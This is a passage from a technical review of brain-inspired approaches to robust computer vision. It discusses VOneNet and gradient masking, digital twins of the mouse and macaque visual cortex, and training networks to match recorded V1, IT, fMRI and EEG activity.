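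Dapello and colleagues had anticipated that noise could interfere with attacks that rely on gradients. Real spike counts are whole numbers, so they change in jumps and leave an attacker without a usable gradient. The VOneBlock instead uses continuous noise. It draws a random number separately and multiplies it by the square root of the unit's response, so the attacker can still calculate how changing a pixel affects the output. The researchers also averaged ten gradients, calculated with different noise, at each step of an attack, which lowered VOneNet's accuracy under attack from 52.8% to 51.1%.

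They then tested the result against stronger attacks. On 500 images with a budget of 1/255, averaging 128 gradients and tuning the size of the attack's steps reduced accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Using up to 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half a point. Larger budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as they should if the attack is working. With the noise switched off, a different attack that searches along the boundary between categories gave nearly the same results as the main one.

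The failure to run AutoAttack is weak evidence against all this, because it produced no accuracy figure for any VOne model. AutoAttack can also be adapted to models that use noise. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack and tested it on several randomised defences in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). They averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out one attack that noise makes unreliable. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also combined AutoAttack with averaging. Hoak and colleagues used perturbations of up to 1/255, the same limit as Dapello and colleagues, so a modified AutoAttack would have given directly comparable figures.

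A continuous model can still mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end through which an attacker can calculate gradients normally. A standard 50-step attack reduced accuracy by only a few per cent, but an attack designed to bypass the masking succeeded almost every time. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models uses only gradients, so it could also miss this masking.

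VOneNet doesn't behave like that front end, because ordinary gradient attacks greatly reduce its accuracy. Together with the results without noise, this suggests that the gain is real for very small changes. But it may be smaller than the published figures, and a test that bypassed the V1 model's gradients would be more convincing than the tests Dapello and colleagues reported. Even on the most favourable reading, VOneNet does not withstand the larger changes that adversarially trained models can.

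### Retina, normalisation, fovea and feedback

VOneNet starts at V1, but visual signals first pass through the retina and the thalamus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. Many cells there respond to the difference between a small spot and its surroundings, so the overall brightness of a scene has little effect on them. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of these early stages to a CNN, either alone or in front of a VOneBlock. The researchers used a smaller version of ImageNet for these tests and removed the VOneBlock's noise. Any benefit therefore comes from the filters and the early processing, and the results avoid the uncertainty about attacking a noisy network.

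Dapello and colleagues also suggested adding divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. A simple version is:

Rᵢ = xᵢ / (s + Σxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the unit's original response, the sum covers the unit and its neighbours, and s is a constant. Suppose that s is 4, the unit responds with 8, and its two neighbours each respond with 4. The unit's normalised response is 8/20, or 0.40. If fog halves the contrast, the original responses fall to 4, 2 and 2, but the unit's normalised response falls only to 4/12, or 0.33. VOneNet lacks this step, which may be one reason it did badly in fog and at low contrast. However, researchers have mainly added such mechanisms to CNNs to explain V1 activity better, not to make the networks robust.

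Engineers can also copy the fovea, the small central part of the retina that resolves fine detail. A foveated network samples the middle of an image densely and the edges sparsely. Fine patterns that an attacker adds near the edges therefore tend to average out, although a uniform change across a whole patch would survive. The network also loses real detail near the edges, so it may need to look at several points in the image, as people do.

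All these designs still process an image in a single pass. Recurrent connections, within an area or back to an earlier one, could let a network correct its initial interpretation, as Elsayed and colleagues suggested people do. But recurrence is not enough by itself. CORnet-S, one of the networks that Dapello and colleagues tested, already had recurrent connections, yet without the VOneBlock the stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to nearly chance.

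*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) studies feedback from later areas to earlier ones. The networks combined sights and sounds, and the feedback adjusted how strongly earlier units responded. A network with connections modelled on the human brain relied more on vision than on sound, much as people do. The journal's assessment describes the benefits for learning and robustness as "modest but meaningful". That is encouraging, but the task was quite different from recognising photographs under noise or attack.

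### A front end that resembles V2

Researchers know less about what V2 computes than about what V1 computes, so it is harder to specify fixed filters for V2. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, instead let a network learn its filters under constraints based on the brain. The network has three stages, representing V1, V2 and V4, and each covers a larger part of the image than the one before. Each stage learns from its own loss, whereas ordinary training uses backpropagation to send error signals from the final layer through the whole network, which many neuroscientists consider implausible in a brain.

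The training data are eight-frame videos made by gradually shifting and zooming the view of ImageNet photographs. A stage scores well if it responds similarly to all the frames of one video but differently to different videos. To calculate the score, the researchers scale each response to length 1 and average the responses to each video. The more similar the responses, the longer the average. Two responses of (1, 0) have an average of length 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. The researchers then put the averages for many videos into a matrix and maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is also larger when the averages differ between videos. For two videos, it is 2 if the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1.41 if both are (1, 0).

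After this training, Yerxa and colleagues froze one, two or all three stages and trained the remaining layers to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested the networks on the out-of-distribution images in Model-vs-Human and compared them with versions of AlexNet, on which they had based their design. As a control, they also froze early stages with random weights.

| Network | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
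|---|---|---|
| Trained stages up to V2, frozen | 48.5% | 0.186 |
| Trained V1 stage only, frozen | 46.1% | 0.172 |
| Trained stages up to V4, frozen | 45.3% | 0.165 |
| Ordinary AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| Adversarially trained AlexNet | 39.1% | 0.176 |
| Random stages up to V2, frozen | 39.5% | 0.169 |

The V2 version did best on both measures. It scored 9 points higher on the unusual images than the network with random stages frozen at the same depth, so the way the stages learned mattered. But its error consistency was only 0.021 higher than that of ordinary AlexNet, and it was much less accurate than ordinary AlexNet on standard ImageNet photographs.

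Some of the benefit may come from the training videos, which included random noise, changes in contrast and greyscale frames, all of which Model-vs-Human tests. The networks with random front ends do not control for this exposure, because their frozen stages learned nothing from the videos. Yerxa and colleagues did not test any adversarial attacks, so their result does not show whether a V2-like front end would resist them, which is VOneNet's main strength.

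### Untrained networks that already resemble visual cortex

The structure of a CNN can make it resemble the brain even before training. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) built dozens of untrained CNNs, transformers and fully connected networks, and compared their responses to pictures with brain activity in people and other primates. According to SciTechDaily, adding more units made little difference to the transformers and fully connected networks, but similar changes made the CNNs more brain-like, until they rivalled conventional networks trained on millions of images or more.

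*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* uses an evolutionary search to find CNN structures that match the brain. The resulting networks, with random weights, matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutengger, 2026), a small study with brain scans from three people, found that untrained CNNs resembled V1 as closely as trained ones did.

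The resemblance may not extend through the whole visual system. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that CNNs with random weights predict activity well only in the earlier areas. The resemblance also depends on how researchers measure it. Yerxa and colleagues found that a random network could predict V1 neurons almost as well as a trained one if it could combine hundreds of units for each neuron. When they allowed only a few units, the trained network predicted them much better. A large random network contains so many features that some combination of them will probably fit a neuron, even if no single unit behaves like it.

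Bonner argues that a brain-like structure gives a network a good starting point and could help it learn faster. This argument is about learning rather than robustness, and an untrained network cannot yet recognise anything. Even after training, a close match to the brain does not guarantee robustness. VOneNet predicts V1 activity almost equally well with and without its noise, but removing the noise lowers its accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 20.5%.

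## Recording brain activity and turning it into a training target

VOneNet's designers could work from published measurements of V1, but training a network to match brain activity requires the recordings themselves, which are scarce and noisy.

### What each recording method measures

The largest datasets come from calcium imaging in mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell fires. Researchers fit a small window in the skull and scan the tissue with a laser while the mouse watches a screen, its head fixed above a treadmill. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded between 8,000 and 10,300 neurons at once in each of four mice. Each signal came from one neuron, but the laser scanned that neuron only about six times a second, or once every five frames of video.

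A single reading is also very noisy. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, built one of the most accurate models of mouse visual cortex so far. On a standard set of tests, its predictions correlated with neurons' single-trial responses at only 0.30 to 0.45. Some of the shortfall comes from the model's errors, but much of it is probably variation that no model could predict.

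In macaques, researchers mostly use electrodes, which detect the electrical spikes of one neuron or a few neighbours with millisecond timing, but record far fewer neurons. The macaque datasets that Mineault and colleagues list contain 102 to 458 neurons and 450 to 24,075 images. *Correspondence between Monkey Visual Cortices and Layers of a Saliency Map Model* describes a procedure in which the monkey saw 64 images for 200 milliseconds each, with a blank screen in between, and the whole set appeared 25 or 30 times.

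Researchers show each image many times and average the responses to reduce noise. A neuron that fires four spikes on average also has a variance of about four, so a single trial could easily give two spikes or six. Averaging 25 trials cuts the standard deviation from about 2 to 0.4. But showing 64 images 25 times each takes 1,600 presentations, enough to show 1,600 different images once.

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in the human visual cortex, so they mostly record from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each of which averages over tens of thousands of neurons. The widely used Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI recordings from eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. Mineault and colleagues warn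 that many models explain fMRI data equally well, which makes the data a weak guide to what a network should represent.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks timing as finely as electrodes in the brain do, but each sensor picks up the summed activity of millions of neurons. The response to one image is usually much smaller than the background activity. If the background is five times as large as the response, averaging 100 trials still leaves noise half the size of the response.

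### From raw responses to a digital twin

Raw responses make a poor training target, partly because they are noisy. In a simulation by Mineault and colleagues, enough noise removed all the benefit of matching a robust "brain". The responses also depend on where the animal was looking and whether it was running, neither of which is a property of the image. And each session records different neurons, often with different images, so researchers can't simply combine the sessions into one table.

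A digital twin deals with all three problems by learning to predict the responses. The version that Wang and colleagues built for mice has four parts:

- The perspective module uses a camera trained on the mouse's pupil to work out how the eye has rotated. It then traces rays of light from the retina to the screen to reconstruct what the mouse saw.
- The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of how active and alert the mouse is.
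- The core, which all the neurons share, is a large network that turns the video and this summary into 512 features at each position in the scene.
- The readout gives each neuron a position in the scene and 512 weights. It predicts the neuron's activity from the weighted sum of the features at that position.

During training, the twin minimises r − y log r, summed over all neurons and moments, where r is the predicted response and y the recorded one. If a neuron fires two spikes the first time an image appears and four the second time, the total loss is 2r − 6 log r, which is smallest when r is 3, the average. Nothing in the image indicates which showing will produce more spikes, so the twin learns to predict the average response. It can do this even if no image appears twice, because the shared core learns from what different images have in common.

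Removing the perspective module, which corrects for eye movement, lowered prediction accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the modulation module, which corrects for behaviour, lowered it by only 2.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to the amount of training data.

Once trained, a twin can be used for experiments that would be impractical in an animal. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) used twins to predict how 116,705 mouse neurons from separate recordings would respond to the same films. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for those that most and least activate neurons in macaque V4. Showing them all to a monkey once would take 133 hours at 0.4 seconds per image. Li and colleagues trained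 an image classifier to resemble mouse V1, using targets from a predictive model of this kind.

### How much recording a twin needs

A noisy neuron makes even a perfect model look bad, so researchers score twins only on the variation that a model could explain. The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) is:

FEVE = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

Here V is the total variance of the neuron's responses, N is the variance due to noise, and E is the model's mean squared error. Suppose V is 5 and N is 4, so the images account for a variance of 1. A model with an error of 4.2 explains 16% of the total variance, but its FEVE is 1 − (4.2 − 4)/1, or 80%. Even a perfect model of this neuron would have a correlation of only √(1/5), or about 0.45, with single-trial responses.

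Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4, and found that FEVE follows an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

In this formula, t is the recording time, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. FEVE is 50% when z is 0 and 80% when z is about 1.39. By extending the curves, they projected that an average FEVE of 80% would take 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4.

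They also derived the same curve for a simple linear model. If the variance due to the images is 1, the noise variance is s and the readout has M weights, then n trials give a FEVE of about n / (n + Ms). With 100 weights and a noise variance of 4, it takes 400 trials to reach 50% and 1,600 to reach 80%.

The projections are rough because the studies used different images and prepared their data differently, and most reported performance on test images similar to those in training, which is the easiest case. The 26 hours of recording projected for V4 would also be difficult to collect, because a session with Neuropixels, a type of high-density probe, lasts three or four hours at most. Researchers would have to follow the same neurons over several days.

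### Why the core needs more data than the readout

Sharing a core between animals reduces the recording time needed for each neuron, but learning the core takes a lot of data. The core also limits how well the twin can predict each neuron. If the core's features can explain at most 70% of a neuron's explainable variance, recording that neuron for longer won't take the twin beyond 70%.

Mineault and colleagues fitted separate curves for the two parts, using a 2021 study of mouse V1 by Lurz and colleagues. The slope a was 1.13 for the readout, where data means recording time, and 0.15 for the core, where it means recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. To move either curve from 50% to 80%, z has to rise by 1.39, so the logarithm of the amount of data has to rise by 1.39/a:

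- Readout: 1.39/1.13 = 1.23, and e^1.23 is about 3.4, so it needs 3.4 times as much data.
- Core: 1.39/0.15 = 9.2, and e^9.2 is about 10,000, so it needs 10,000 times as much data.

These figures assume natural logarithms, as in the derivation for the linear model. With base 10, the gap would be far larger. A factor of 10,000 is well outside the range of the fitted data, so it is evidence only that the core improves very slowly. But data for the core can come from any number of animals, whereas each neuron's readout needs recordings of that neuron.

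### A shared core for new mice

Wang and colleagues tested how well a shared core transfers to new animals. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural video clips. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the clips included action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice see movement much better than detail.

The researchers then froze the core and fitted the other three modules to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of recording from each. For comparison, they trained the entire network from scratch on each new mouse. They scored both versions by normalised correlation, which is the correlation with the recorded responses divided by the correlation a perfect model would reach.

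| Test | Normalised correlation | Recording needed with the shared core | Recording needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New natural videos | 0.65 | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Drifting striped patches | 0.55 | 16 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

Mineault and colleagues summarise the reduction in recording time as 16 minutes instead of 76. That figure matches the result for striped patches, but on natural videos the reduction was closer to half. The result for striped patches is more impressive because neither version had seen any during training. The shared core also helped with moving dots, flashing dots, noise patterns and still photographs.

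Squaring a normalised correlation gives a rough estimate of FEVE, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. About 15 minutes of recording therefore gives a useful twin of a new mouse, but the twin still misses more than half of the predictable variation in the neurons' responses.

### Larger datasets and primate twins

Willeke and colleagues have since used far more data, from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice over 323 sessions. Making their model larger helped only up to about 80 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Adding data kept helping, but slowly, as the flat curve for the core would suggest. When one of their smaller models predicted neural activity from video and past activity, its single-trial correlation rose from 0.25 with 8 sessions of training data to 0.32 with 323. They suspect the gains were slow partly because what the mice saw wasn't varied enough.

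Primate twins are closer to human vision but are built from much less data. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes twins of macaque V1 and V4 that include only the neurons whose average responses they predict with a correlation above 0.4. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a coarser twin, based on imaging the surface of V4 in three macaques. This twin predicts the average activity of patches 90 micrometres wide, rather than of single neurons.

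With so little data, researchers often borrow a core from a network trained on photographs. According to the Swiss university EPFL, collecting more brain responses for the readout is the most reliable way to improve such a model, while the gains from more training on images level off. However, a borrowed core can make it unclear whether a model's robustness comes from the brain. The V4 twin in *Letting the neural code speak* uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as its core and learns only the readouts from the monkey's brain responses. If a classifier became more robust by imitating this twin, the robustness might come from the ResNet-50 instead of from V4.

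Imaging is improving much faster than electrode recording. From 151 papers, Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 1.6 years with calcium imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. If these trends continue, they expect imaging to reach 10 million neurons by 2035, and electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common by then. A 10,000-fold increase would take about 13 doublings, or 21 years with imaging and 69 with electrodes, so pooling data across sessions and animals is a much quicker way to improve a core.

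### The shortage of responses to adversarial images

Almost all of these recordings were made with unaltered images and videos. Mineault and colleagues single out the lack of recordings made with adversarial images as a bottleneck. Without them, researchers can only hope that a network trained on the brain's responses to ordinary photographs will also respond to adversarial images as the brain does.

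A digital twin can't easily fill the gap, because it is also a neural network and may have weaknesses that the brain lacks. Wang and colleagues tested their twin on unfamiliar patterns, but these weren't designed to fool it. Guo and colleagues' attacks on a monkey's IT sites grew stronger as their model learned from earlier attacks, so the original model had missed many of the changes that the neurons were sensitive to.

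That experiment covered few sites, and the human data are coarser. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) uses fMRI to compare how people's brains and a CNN represent adversarial images, but fMRI can miss large changes in individual neurons if they cancel out within a voxel. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests models of the human face, body and scene areas with image changes too small for people to see, and notes that the effect of such targeted noise on real voxels is unknown.

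Mineault and colleagues propose recording responses to attacks in a loop like the one Guo's team used. They would then train the twin adversarially while keeping its predictions close to the measured responses. This would add to an already long recording schedule. Each round of attacks depends on the responses to the previous round, so researchers could not prepare all the images in advance.

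## Training a vision network to match recorded brain activity

Researchers can train a network to match the brain's responses to ordinary photographs and test whether it becomes more robust, even without recordings made with adversarial images. The usual method, neural regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's representations differ from the brain's. The network still learns to classify labelled images. Many sets of weights would do that well, and the penalty steers training towards the more brain-like ones.

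*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first papers to test this idea, using recordings from mouse V1.

### A similarity table from mouse V1

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each, and used calcium imaging to record about 8,000 neurons at a time. They showed 5,000 of the photographs once and the other 100 ten times each, which let them measure how consistently each neuron responded to the same image.

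Each neuron received a weight based on its reliability:

w = σ / η

The researchers multiplied each neuron's responses by a weight, σ/η, so that unreliable neurons had less influence. Here σ² is the variance of the neuron's average response from one image to another, and η² is the variance of its response between showings of the same image. A neuron with a variance of 4 between images and 16 between showings has a weight of 2/4, or 0.5.

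They then subtracted each neuron's average response and calculated the cosine similarity between the responses to each pair of images. Without the subtraction, neurons that fire a lot whatever the mouse sees would make the responses to all images look similar. The 5,000 photographs shown once form about 12.5 million pairs.

The brain's response to a single showing of a photograph is too noisy to give a good similarity table. For the 100 repeated photographs, similarities based on single showings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over all showings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a digital twin, a small CNN that predicted the brain's responses from the photograph, the mouse's running speed, and the size and position of its pupil. Similarities calculated from the twin's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the same averages. The final target was the average of the similarity tables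 from eight recording sessions.

### The joint loss

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and match the mouse table at the same time. The total loss is:

L = L_task + α × L_similarity

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the strength of the brain penalty. S_network is the similarity between two photographs in the network, and S_brain is the similarity between the same two photographs in the mouse brain. The function arctanh(s) equals ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)], which stretches the scale as s approaches 1 or −1.

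Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.6 in the brain and 0.2 in the network. The arctanh values are 0.693 and 0.203, so the loss is 0.490², or about 0.24. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is still 0.4, but the arctanh values are 1.472 and 0.549, and the loss is about 0.85, which is 3.5 times as large. Training therefore puts more weight on matching pairs that the brain represents as nearly identical.

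Li and colleagues set α to 20 for their main results, so the first pair contributes 4.8. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among the ten CIFAR-10 categories has a classification loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The brain penalty can therefore be a large part of the total loss that the network is trained to reduce.

It wasn't obvious which layer of the network should match V1, so the researchers let training decide. They calculated the similarities at five layers, spread evenly through the network, and combined them:

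S_network = γ₁S₁ + γ₅S₅ + γ₉S₉ + γ₁₃S₁₃ + γ₁₇S₁₇

The weights γ are positive and add up to 1. Each starts at 0.2 and changes as the network learns. One weight usually rose to almost 1 while the others fell to almost 0. The largest weight was typically on layer 5, though in some runs it was on layer 1 or layer 9. One would expect V1-like responses in an early layer, but Li and colleagues note that training tends to favour whichever layer is easiest to adjust.

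Each training step used one batch of CIFAR-10 images for the classification loss and one batch of photograph pairs for the similarity loss. This roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. None of the training images contained added noise.

### Results under noise and attack

At the highest noise level, the network trained on the mouse table classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images. The researchers found the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-100.

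They also trained networks on three other targets:

- **Shuffled similarities:** the mouse table with its values assigned to the wrong pairs.
- **VGG features:** similarities from a layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier. Earlier research had found that this layer resembled V1 particularly well.
- **Raw responses:** similarities calculated directly from the recordings, without the digital twin.

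The shuffled table and the VGG features both made the network more accurate on noisy images, but not as much as the mouse table did. The raw responses did not help as much as the mouse table either, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the recordings.

To measure robustness to attack, they took 1,000 images and looked for the smallest change to each one that made the network make a mistake. The table gives the median size of these changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A higher median means a more robust network, because it takes a larger change to fool it.

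| Training target | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse table gave the best result on both measures, but the shuffled table produced about half the improvement. The gain was also small in absolute terms. A change of 0.0034 is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so an attacker who could alter each pixel by a single step would still fool the network on more than half the images. Li and colleagues report a figure of 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times as high. They note that adversarial training works less well against kinds of change it was not designed for, and suggest combining it with neural regularisation.

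They later ran more attacks and argued that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the gain, because attacks that alter as few pixels as possible worked equally well on all the networks. However, the caption to their results lists resistance to these attacks among the measures that the mouse table improved, so the argument is hard to assess.

### Predicting macaque V1 as a second task

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to predict each neuron's response instead of matching a similarity table. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques while the animals viewed 24,075 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. They then trained a model of these neurons, called a digital twin, on the recordings and used it to predict the neurons' responses to all 100,000 training images in Tiny ImageNet,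 a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

They then trained a VGG-19 network to name the object in each image and predict the 458 responses. Both tasks used the first five convolutional layers, but only object naming used the later layers.

Li and colleagues had set the strength of the brain penalty by hand, but here the network learned the balance between the tasks:

L = L_class / σ_c² + L_brain / (2σ_b²) + log σ_c + log σ_b

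Increasing σ_b reduces the weight of the brain task but also increases log σ_b, so training cannot keep lowering the total loss by raising σ_b indefinitely. For any given L_brain, the total is lowest when σ_b² equals L_brain, which makes the second term ½. If L_brain falls from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, its weight rises from 1 to 5. Likewise, the first term is ½ at its best setting, where σ_c² is twice L_class. The two weighted losses are therefore equal, whatever units the original losses are in.

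Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 common corruptions. For each one, they divided the accuracy of the network trained on predicted V1 responses by that of an ordinary VGG-19. The ratios averaged 118%. The V1-trained network did better than the ordinary one on 9 of the 14 corruptions, mainly types of noise, blur and digital damage, but not on weather effects such as fog.

Training directly on the recorded responses gave a score of 109%. The twin probably helped by removing noise, as it did for Li and colleagues, and by supplying responses to the same images the network was learning to classify. With shuffled responses the score was 98%, so mismatched brain data did not help in this experiment.

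The second task reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 49.3% to 46.3%. Shuffled responses reduced it further, to 44.7%.

The researchers also tested whether responses to ordinary images can transfer robustness in principle. They trained the early layers of one network on corrupted images, then calculated its responses to unaltered images and used them in place of the monkey's. A new network trained on these responses became nearly as robust as the first, even though it had never seen a corrupted image. This is encouraging because few recordings have been made with altered images. However, the two networks had the same architecture, and the experiment covered corruptions rather than attacks.

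To find out what the V1 data had changed, Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy images from the activity of the shared layers, limiting the total contrast so that each reconstruction could keep only what the layer was most sensitive to. Reconstructions from the ordinary network kept more of the background noise, while those from the V1-trained network emphasised edges and the main object. The researchers stress that this difference is only correlated with robustness and may not be the cause.

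### Matching macaque IT

V1 responds to simple features, so a network that imitates it still has to learn most of object recognition from labels. Joel Dapello, who led the work on VOneNet, turned to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the other end of the visual pathway. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used IT recordings from six macaques, three for training and three for testing.

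They started with a CORnet-S network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, and trained all its layers further. For the brain penalty they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two similarity tables as wholes:

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

K is the brain's table of similarities and L is the network's, both adjusted so that each row and column averages zero. CKA equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. It is therefore less strict than the loss Li and colleagues used, because the network has to reproduce only the pattern of similarities, not their exact values.

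After training, the network resembled the inferior temporal (IT) cortex more closely, even for images and monkeys not used in training, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of the three monkeys it was trained on. It also became more robust to adversarial attacks.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues also tested how well networks matched human behaviour, which the V1 studies had not done. They compared people's and networks' performance image by image and found that networks with more IT-like representations matched people better.

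### Using human fMRI

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared seven areas of the human visual pathway in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. The areas ranged from V1 to temporal-occipital cortex (TO), a region near the front of the pathway. They used fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset to train a separate model to predict activity in each area. Each model supplied the brain targets for one ResNet-18 as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

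All seven networks were more robust to attack than an ordinary ResNet-18. Robustness generally increased along the pathway, with V1 and V2 helping least, V4 helping more, and TO helping most. The order was the same under several other attacks, including AutoAttack, which had failed to run on VOneNet. It also held when the researchers froze the networks and used them to caption photographs. On CIFAR-100, the order was the same but the gains were smaller.

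Training on random targets or on responses to the wrong images gave no clear benefit. Shao, Ma and colleagues also trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network respond more smoothly. These networks didn't develop the same preference for shape over texture as networks trained to match activity in later brain areas, even when their responses were about as smooth.

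One weakness is that the main results give accuracy under attack as a fraction of each network's accuracy on unaltered images. On this measure, a network that falls from 60% to 30% looks more robust than one that falls from 70% to 33%, because it keeps 50% of its accuracy rather than 47%. Yet the second network still gets more of the attacked images right.

Two members of the team, Zhenan Shao and Diane Beck, later looked for the cause of the improvement. One suggestion was that brain data makes networks rely less on fine detail, which attackers can easily alter. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* by measuring how coarse or fine the successful attacks on each network were. The more robust networks relied more on very coarse structure, with fewer than 3.5 cycles of light and dark across the image (correlation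 with robustness 0.87), and on a band from 28 to 56 cycles, which people depend on to recognise objects (0.98).

The researchers then trained new networks to have these preferences without brain data, by scrambling all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. A preference for the band that people use made the networks less robust. A preference for coarse structure improved robustness modestly at best, even though it changed which frequencies the networks relied on far more than the brain data had. The shift in frequencies therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of training on brain data, and the main cause of the improvement is still unknown.

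### Using human EEG

EEG is much cheaper than fMRI. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG recordings from ten people who each saw 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. This is a different team from the one that ran adversarial attacks on a monkey's IT neurons. They averaged the responses to four showings of each photograph and kept the data from 17 sensors over the back of the head.

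They added a second output to a ResNet-50 to predict the signal at each sensor at 100 moments between 0.2 seconds before the photograph appeared and 0.8 seconds after. They tried 24 designs for this output and trained each one separately on each person's data, from three random starting points, giving 720 networks.

The best design used the last two of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers. It raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 percentage points under an attack that limited the overall size of the change to the image, and by 4.4 points under an attack that limited the change to each pixel. A simple design that used only the last block raised accuracy by 1.9 and 1.2 points, respectively.

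Networks that predicted the EEG more accurately tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The link was strongest for the signal between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. Training on shuffled or random EEG also made networks somewhat more robust, so part of the gain did not depend on what people saw.

The researchers describe an overall change of size 1 as a strong attack, but if spread evenly, it changes each value by less than one step out of 255. Most of the per-pixel attacks were even weaker, with seven of the ten strengths in the average allowing a change of at most 0.001, or about a quarter of a step.

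### Matching several areas at once

If V1 and IT recordings can each improve a network, using both might help more. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) tested this in *Monkey upload* with CORnet-Z, a small CNN with layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. They matched three of its layers to macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT while the network learned to classify CIFAR-100 images. They then tested the network on 19 types of image corruption.

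They compared three losses:

- **DCCA** looks for combinations of network units and combinations of neurons that correlate as strongly as possible.
- **InfoNCE** rewards the network when its representation of an image is closer to the brain's response to that image than to its responses to other images.
- **VICReg** pulls the two representations of an image together, while making sure that their features vary between images and do not duplicate one another.

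Testing 19 corruptions at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one apparent improvement by chance, so Jain and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, VICReg improved accuracy on contrast, saturation, fog and frost, InfoNCE improved it only on contrast, and DCCA did not improve it on any corruption. In a separate comparison using DCCA, matching a single brain area helped only when that area was IT, and only on pixelated and compressed images.

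Jain and colleagues also shuffled the recordings, which made the DCCA network much less accurate on every corruption. The correct recordings had not made this network reliably better than an ordinary one, so the drop mainly shows that the wrong data did harm. The VICReg results are more informative, because the network trained with the correct recordings did better than the ordinary network and, on nine corruptions, better than the network trained with shuffled recordings. Shuffling made no difference with InfoNCE.

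These gains are weaker than those Safarani and colleagues reported, perhaps because Jain and colleagues trained directly on the recordings, which covered 7,250 images in V1 and 3,200 in the other areas. They propose generating more data with a digital twin.

### Choosing the data, the loss and the weight

The studies used such different data and tests that their results are hard to rank:

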